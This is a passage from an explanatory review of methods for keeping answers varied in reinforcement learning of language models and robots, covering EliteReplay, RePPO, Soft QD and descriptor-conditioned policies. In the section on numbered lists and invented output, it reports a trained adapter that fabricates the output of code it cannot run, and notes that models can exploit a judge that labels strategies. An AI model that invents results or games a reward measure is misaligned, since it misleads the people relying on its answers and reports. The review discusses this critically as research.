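EliteReplay unexpectedly improved accuracy in maths, which was not part of the training. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose to 35.5% from the untrained model's 28.3%, while that of three of the rivals fell to between 25% and 27%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay may work like rehearsal and reduce forgetting. They did not count strategies in maths, so the result is evidence only about accuracy.

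### How many of the old strategies survived

U@k doesn't show whether a trained model still finds the strategies it found before training. Moussa and colleagues checked this on the 825 BIRD questions for which the untrained model had found at least two correct strategies. EliteReplay retained 62% of those strategies on average, while the other methods retained between 34% and 39%. On Spider, EliteReplay retained 60% and the other methods between 30% and 37%.

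These losses can't be compared directly with those in the maths runs of Yu and colleagues, which look far smaller, because the two studies measure retention differently. In the maths runs, 84% of strategies survived even under the most damaging objective. Yu and colleagues compare effective numbers, in which rare strategies count for little, whereas Moussa and colleagues count every strategy equally. If a model uses one strategy 90% of the time and five others 2% each, then loses all five, its effective number falls from 1.63 to 1, a retention of 61%. By an equal count, it has kept one strategy in six, or 17%.

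Counting rare strategies equally also makes the measure sensitive to chance. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a fresh set of 128 samples, even if training has changed nothing. The untrained model would therefore score below 100% if sampled again. Moussa and colleagues do not report resampling it, so it is hard to say how much of the missing 38% was lost in training. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because the same problem affects all of them.

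On individual questions, nearly all the correct answers from each of the rival methods often used the same strategy, sometimes one that the untrained model had rarely used. This fits the simulations in which chance determines which of several equally good answers becomes dominant.

### Requests with two readings

The best evidence that the variety is useful comes from ambiguous questions. AmbiQT is a test set, derived from Spider, in which every question has two valid readings. One question asks for "the average earnings across all poker players". The database has one table of individual earnings and another that already contains an average, so a query could calculate the average or look it up.

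For 500 such questions, Moussa and colleagues measured how often a set of samples included a correct query for each reading.

| Model | Both readings covered in 128 samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% |
| GRPO | 4.2% |
| Best of the other trained methods | 14.2% |
| EliteReplay | 27.0% |

GRPO training removed almost all of the untrained model's ability to cover both readings. EliteReplay preserved much more of it, but still scored ten points below the untrained model, which covered both readings for 23.0% of questions with only 32 samples and 30.1% with 64.

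The archive was not designed for ambiguity. It accepted a query only if its result matched that of the single reference answer, and the GRPO reward used the same test, so a query based on a different interpretation would usually fail it. The improvement is therefore probably a side effect of keeping different query structures available, since another interpretation often needs another table or column. An archive that used the interpretation as a descriptor might do better, but it would need a verifier that accepts more than one answer.

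A user is also unlikely to look through 128 queries. To be helpful in practice, a system would have to draw many samples, detect that the correct-looking ones fall into two groups, and show one from each. Asking the model for a query for each possible reading would take less computation, and Jain and colleagues' experiments on naming the difference suggest that it could work. Moussa and colleagues did not test this approach.

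### Redundant joins and other limits

A syntax tree shows clearly and repeatably whether two queries differ, but not whether a user would care about the difference. The paper lists five strategies for a Spider question that asks for the professionals who have not treated any dogs. Three are recognised ways of finding records without a match. The other two add an unnecessary join to one of these, and one of the two also adds an unnecessary grouping. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that these last two are not really different operations, but each still adds to the count.

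A different strategy can also be worse. Another question asks for the three highest-rated television series, and one of the accepted queries first removes every series rated at or below the average, so it returns three series only if at least three are above average. It passed because it gave the right result on the one database it was checked on.

The figure of 9.1 strategies per question therefore probably overstates how many solutions a database engineer would call different. The count is also not entirely independent of the search. It leaves out the labeller's approach names, but EliteReplay searched for variety in many of the same features that the test then measured, including joins, inner queries, aggregation, set operations and sorting with a limit. No people judged whether the differences were meaningful.

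All the training used database queries and one model with 4 billion parameters. Moussa and colleagues expect the approach to work for other tasks with verifiable answers, such as algorithmic coding, but warn that maths will be harder because its strategies have no clear structural form. Maths solutions would need a judge to sort them, which would bring disagreements about how they should be sorted.

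The search also takes a lot of computation. Training itself generates 102,400 answers (128 questions, eight answers each, for 100 steps), and the 72,000 candidates for the archive add about 70% to that, not counting the labeller's work. DPH-F generates fewer extra answers, 40,000, by sampling the untrained model eight times on each of the 5,000 training questions before training starts. A developer can reuse the archive in later runs with the same starting model without repeating the search.

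Finally, the archive is fixed and contains only solutions from the untrained model. Prompting for particular approaches can produce queries that the model would rarely write otherwise, so replaying them can make some strategies more common. But on BIRD, the trained model found more strategies than the untrained one only up to about 64 samples, and at 128 the untrained model found more. The archive also has no solutions to the 220 questions that the untrained model never solved during the search, and none are added if the model learns to solve them later. *DyJR* replays recent correct answers from the model being trained, so it can include new solutions, but it has no grid to reserve places for rare ones. A MAP-Elites archive that kept growing during reinforcement learning could in principle include new solutions and keep the rare ones, but the labeller would have to run throughout training.

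## Training several models to differ along chosen features

EliteReplay is meant to preserve several solutions within one model. Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), published by Hedayatian and colleagues in October 2026, instead trains several models at once. The developer chooses a descriptor and the number of models, and reinforcement learning then increases each model's reward while making the models differ on that descriptor.

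RePPO does not use a MAP-Elites archive because the grid becomes unmanageable as features are added. With ten levels per feature, four features require 10,000 cells and sixteen require 10¹⁶. Even 10,000 cells are impractical if each holds a large neural network.

### Total quality minus overlap

The objective comes from Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, who compare each solution to a lamp in descriptor space. Solution n has quality $f_n$, which sets the lamp's brightness, and descriptor $b_n$, which sets its position. The light at any point b comes from whichever lamp looks brightest there:

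$$v(b) = \max_n\ f_n\exp\left(-\frac{\|b-b_n\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The Soft QD score is the total light across the space. A solution with the same descriptor and quality as an existing one adds nothing, while a good solution in a dark region adds a lot.

This total is hard to compute, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis maximise a lower bound. If two lamps give light u and w at some point, the brighter one gives u + w minus the dimmer one, and the dimmer one gives at most $\sqrt{uw}$. Subtracting $\sqrt{uw}$ for every pair of lamps and adding up over the space gives, apart from a constant factor,

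$$S = \sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|b_i-b_j\|^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

where ℓ² = 8σ². The first sum is total quality, and the second is a penalty for good solutions with similar descriptors. Two solutions of quality 1 score 1 if their descriptors coincide, 1.63 if they are ℓ apart, 1.98 at twice that distance and almost 2 beyond it. The length ℓ therefore sets how different two solutions must be to count as separate. In an image-making task, a larger ℓ gave more variety and lower quality.

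The bound is poor when many solutions are close together. For example, five identical solutions of quality 1 score 5 − 10 = −5, although they give as much light as one.

### From penalty to reward

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis assume that a program can differentiate the quality and the descriptor directly. Reinforcement learning usually can't do this, because a simulator or verifier returns a score without a gradient. RePPO avoids the problem by requiring descriptors that add up over steps, just as rewards do. Let $m_t$ be a list of signals at step t, such as whether each of a robot's feet is touching the ground. Then

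$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad b(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t m_t\Big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and γ is a discount that can make later steps count for less. The two formulas have the same form, so the standard method for estimating the gradient of expected reward also works for each feature of the descriptor.

Write $e_{ki}$ for the exponential in S that compares policies k and i. Differentiating S with respect to the parameters of policy k gives

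$$\nabla_{\theta_k} S = W_k\,\nabla_{\theta_k} f_k + \sum_j c_{k,j}\,\nabla_{\theta_k} b_{k,j}$$

$$W_k = 1-\frac12\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{\frac{f_i}{f_k}}\;e_{ki}, \qquad c_k = \frac{2}{\ell^2}\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{f_kf_i}\;e_{ki}\,(b_k-b_i)$$

A policy gradient is linear in the reward, so the two terms combine into the gradient for a single shaped reward:

$$\tilde r_k = W_k\,r + c_k\cdot m$$

The training program holds $W_k$ and $c_k$ fixed during each update and recalculates them as the policies move. Suppose two policies of quality 1 have descriptors 0 and 0.5 on a single feature, with ℓ = 1. Both have W = 0.61. The first has c = −0.78, so showing the feature lowers its reward, while the second has c = 0.78, so showing it raises its reward. When the descriptors are 2 apart, the magnitude of c is only 0.07, so the pressure to separate fades as the policies move apart. The pressure is zero when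 the two policies coincide, so the first small difference has to arise by chance.

### A fixed task weight and a cap

Training failed when it used the exact value of $W_k$. With five identical policies, $W_k$ is 1 − 4/2 = −1, so each policy is rewarded for doing its task worse. With only two policies that have the same descriptor, the weaker one's weight is negative if its quality is less than a quarter of the other's. These negative weights come from the lower bound, since the full Soft QD score never falls when a solution improves.

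Hedayatian and colleagues tested the exact weight on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. Training collapsed in all three runs, and the best policy's return averaged 282, compared with 8,336 when they fixed the weight at 1. Policies that had learned low-return behaviour, such as falling over immediately, did not recover.

They also limit how strongly diversity can affect an update. RePPO calculates separate advantages for the task and for each feature, puts them on a common scale and combines them as

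$$\tilde A_k = A_k^{\text{task}} + \sum_j p_{k,j}\,A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \|p_k\|\le C$$

The vector $p_k$ points in the direction that separates policy k from its neighbours, and C caps its length. Without the cap, its length would grow with the policies' returns, which run into the thousands on Humanoid, so it could easily outweigh the task reward. Raising C from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi score of the policies' descriptors from 3.92 to 6.33 with almost no change in average return. At C = 8, the Vendi score was only slightly higher, at 6.70, and the average return was 24% lower than at C = 1. With these changes, RePPO no longer follows the exact gradient of the objective.

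### Five adapters on one language model

For language models, each member of the population is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared model whose weights stay frozen. Sharing the model makes a population practical to train. *PopuLoRA* (2026), which trains populations of adapters for a different purpose, points out that a base model of tens of gigabytes can serve many adapters of tens of megabytes each. However, each member must generate its own training answers, so five members need five times as many as one.

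Hedayatian and colleagues trained five adapters on each of two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, using maths problems and a reward for the correct final answer. The descriptor has four features:

- code, the share of the text inside code blocks
- self-checking, the frequency of phrases such as "let me double-check"
- symbols, the share of the text typeset as mathematics
- markdown, the share of lines that are list items, headings or table rows.

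A program compares each feature with its average in the base model's correct solutions and converts the difference to a number between −1 and 1. Every wrong solution gets 0 on all four features, so a member can't move its descriptor by making mistakes in an unusual style. Because the signals are given only at the last token, any feature that a program can compute from a finished answer would meet the requirement that descriptors be additive.

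The main baseline is five adapters trained independently with the same settings but no diversity pressure. Two other baselines each give the untrained base model five style instructions. "Corners" combines extremes of all four features, for example asking for Python code and an explicit check in flowing paragraphs. "Emphasis" mostly stresses one feature at a time. The table shows results on 1,447 test problems.

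| Method | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 Vendi score | Granite accuracy | Granite Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.320 | – | 0.233 | – |
| Prompts, corners | 0.274 | 1.11 | 0.163 | 1.01 |
| Prompts, emphasis | 0.275 | 1.08 | 0.194 | 1.03 |
| Independent training | 0.423 | 1.04 | 0.560 | 1.03 |
| RePPO | 0.413 | 1.85 | 0.550 | 2.57 |

The Vendi score here compares the members' average descriptors, so its maximum is 5, and it doesn't measure variety within one member's answers. RePPO raised it considerably but lowered accuracy by about one point, mostly because of a single member in each population. A simple word-based classifier could also detect the differences in the text. It identified which RePPO member had written a solution 82% of the time for Qwen3 and 81% for Granite, compared with 41% and 53% for the independently trained members. Guessing at random would be right 20%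 of the time.

The prompting baselines are weaker evidence. Both models were base versions, which have had little or no training in following instructions, and nobody tried the style prompts on the trained adapters. Jain and colleagues got large changes by instructing more capable models, so prompting may work better on an ordinary chat model than it did here.

### Numbered lists and invented output

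The members differ in style much more than in method. One Qwen3 member formats 99% of its solutions as numbered lists. Another includes Python code in 92% of its solutions, almost always after solving the problem in prose. Two others write plain prose and are hard to tell apart.

Hedayatian and colleagues print every member's solution to a problem about seating six girls and two boys in a row with the boys next to each other. All five Qwen3 members use the same method, treating the boys as one unit and calculating 7! × 2! = 10,080. The paper concludes that its descriptors produced differences "mostly in presentation rather than in strategy".

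Some of the variety is harmful. The code-writing member cannot run its programs, so it invents their output, which is correct only about half the time. One Granite member sometimes repeats the same check several times. Both behaviours increase the feature that the descriptor measures.

A new method occasionally appears. For the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6, four of the five Qwen3 members use Heron's formula, while the fifth splits the triangle in two and finds its height. On the seating problem, a Granite member that often checks its work confirms the answer by arranging the girls first and then inserting the pair of boys. These are single examples, and the population solved about as many problems overall as the independent models did. With 40 attempts per problem, RePPO's Qwen3 members solved 71.5% and the independent ones 71.3%. For Granite, the figures were 79.1% and 79.3%.

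RePPO trains models to differ in what the descriptor measures, so getting them to use different strategies would require a descriptor of strategy. The descriptor also averages over all problems, so it can miss differences between members. Suppose one member uses algebra on the first half of a test and geometry on the second, while another does the reverse. They differ on every problem, but both average 50% algebra, so the penalty treats them as identical. Models could also exploit a judge that labelled strategies, as Lee and colleagues found when they rewarded diversity in a judge's labels.

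Hedayatian and colleagues suggest learning descriptors from data or from people's preferences. *AutoQD* (2025) already generates descriptors for control tasks by summarising the situations and actions in each policy's behaviour. But automatically generated descriptors may not capture the features a user cares about, so descriptors learned from preferences seem closer to what a user needs.

Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, train five adapters without a descriptor, maximising the chance that at least one is right when each answers once. Even a model that chose among five methods with equal probability would use all five in five independent attempts only 3.8% of the time, whereas five adapters, each specialised in a different method, could do so every time.

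The five adapters together solved 80.3% of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 74.2% for five samples from one adapter. Making the single adapter five times as large did not help. For 44.0% of the puzzles, exactly one of the five adapters found the solution, and for only 6.0% did all five find it, so the adapters had become complementary. But nobody had chosen how they would differ, and a person who used only one adapter would miss most of the puzzles.

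### Robots and games

In the tests outside language models, RePPO's descriptors came closer to describing strategy. For four simulated walking robots, the descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, so different values meant different gaits. RePPO's 32 Humanoid policies had a Vendi score of 6.38 and an average return of 6,130, compared with 1.28 and 6,744 for policies trained independently. The most diverse archive method, DCRL-ME, from *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), had a Vendi score of 3.27 and an average return of 4,263.

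Average return fell much further on HalfCheetah, another of the robots, from 9,125 with independent training to 4,419, though the best policy's return fell by only about 6%. RePPO had the highest product of average return and Vendi score on all four robots, but its lead over DCRL-ME on HalfCheetah was small.

These scores leave out policies that perform far worse than the best one. Without this threshold, two archive methods look far more diverse than RePPO on Ant, a four-legged robot, because many of their policies stand almost still while holding different legs off the ground. Hedayatian and colleagues raised the threshold for Ant after noticing this.

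Diversity also led to a better solution in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. The descriptor included the submarine's depth. Every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor, while RePPO pushed some policies into shallower water. In four of five runs, RePPO's best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy. The best score per run averaged 3,382 with RePPO and 1,907 with independent training. In the other three games, the two methods' best scores were much closer.

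### Choosing a behaviour on request

A user of a RePPO population can choose only among the members that training produced. A descriptor-conditioned policy is a single model that takes the desired descriptor as an input, so the user can choose the descriptor when making the request.

DCG-MAP-Elites (DCG-ME), by Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues (2023), in *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy*, trains such a policy alongside an archive. If the user asks for descriptor d′ and the robot's behaviour turns out to have descriptor d, the training program multiplies the reward by

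$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|d-d'\|}{L}\right)$$

where L is a length scale. An exact match keeps the full reward, and a miss by L keeps 37% of it. As with Darling's product of quality and diversity, this works only if rewards are never negative.

Faldor and colleagues then tested whether the policy could reproduce the descriptor of every solution in the archive. The table shows the total quality of the archive and of the policy's attempts, in units of 100,000.

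| Task | Archive | Single conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Ant with a trap | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Six-legged robot | 6.5 | 0.96 |
| Two-legged walker | 9.8 | 5.2 |

One network could replace thousands of stored policies on the first two tasks but not on the others.

Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (QDAC), use a constraint and no archive. For each requested list of average features z, the policy maximises its return subject to

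$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s,a)] = z$$

where φ(s, a) lists the features at one step. A user could ask a two-legged robot to keep its first foot on the ground 10% of the time and its second foot 60%. In practice, QDAC allows a small error. An adjustable multiplier puts more weight on the request when the policy misses it, and more on the return when the policy meets it. DOMiNO also uses adjustable multipliers, but to hold its policies above a quality floor, and a user can't request a particular behaviour from it.

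The constraint has to apply to the features' average over time. At any single step a foot is either on the ground (1) or off it (0). If training penalised the distance from a target of 0.6 at each step, the penalty would be 0.4 for contact and 0.6 for no contact, so never lifting the foot would minimise it. Grillotti and colleagues tested a version that penalised each step separately, and it could only keep each foot always down or always up. QDAC avoids this problem by predicting the features' future average.

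On six walking tasks, QDAC produced 15% more diverse behaviour and 38% higher performance than earlier methods. It could also follow requests that conflicted with the task, such as moving backwards when the reward was for moving forwards. When the researchers disabled the motor in a humanoid's left knee, the humanoid could still walk well using one of the behaviours QDAC had learned. Hedayatian and colleagues did not compare RePPO with QDAC, so it is unclear whether a population or a conditioned policy gives better results for the same amount of training.

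Both conditioned methods were tested only on simulated robots. A language model already accepts requests in words but may not follow them. In *DivAlgo*, naming the less common paradigm raised the share of matching programs only to 34.7%. Training could put the requested strategy in the prompt and reward only correct answers that use it. The user would then decide when strategy B appears, and the model would practise B even if it rarely used B unprompted. Training would still require a reliable way to detect whether an answer uses B.

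*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) describes a method that comes close to a conditioned language model without anyone naming the strategies. Altabaa and Lafferty add an input z to an existing model and train it so that different values of z lead to different strategies, while the overall mix of answers stays the same. Ordinary training would let the model ignore z, since it can already produce that mix without z. They therefore give more weight to tokens to which the original model gave low probability, because choices between strategies often occur at those tokens.

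On tasks such as sorting and finding paths through a grid, the values of z matched known strategies, and the same value led to the same strategy on different problems. A user would still have to find out which value gives which strategy. The method preserves the original model's answers without trying to improve them. Altabaa and Lafferty leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work.
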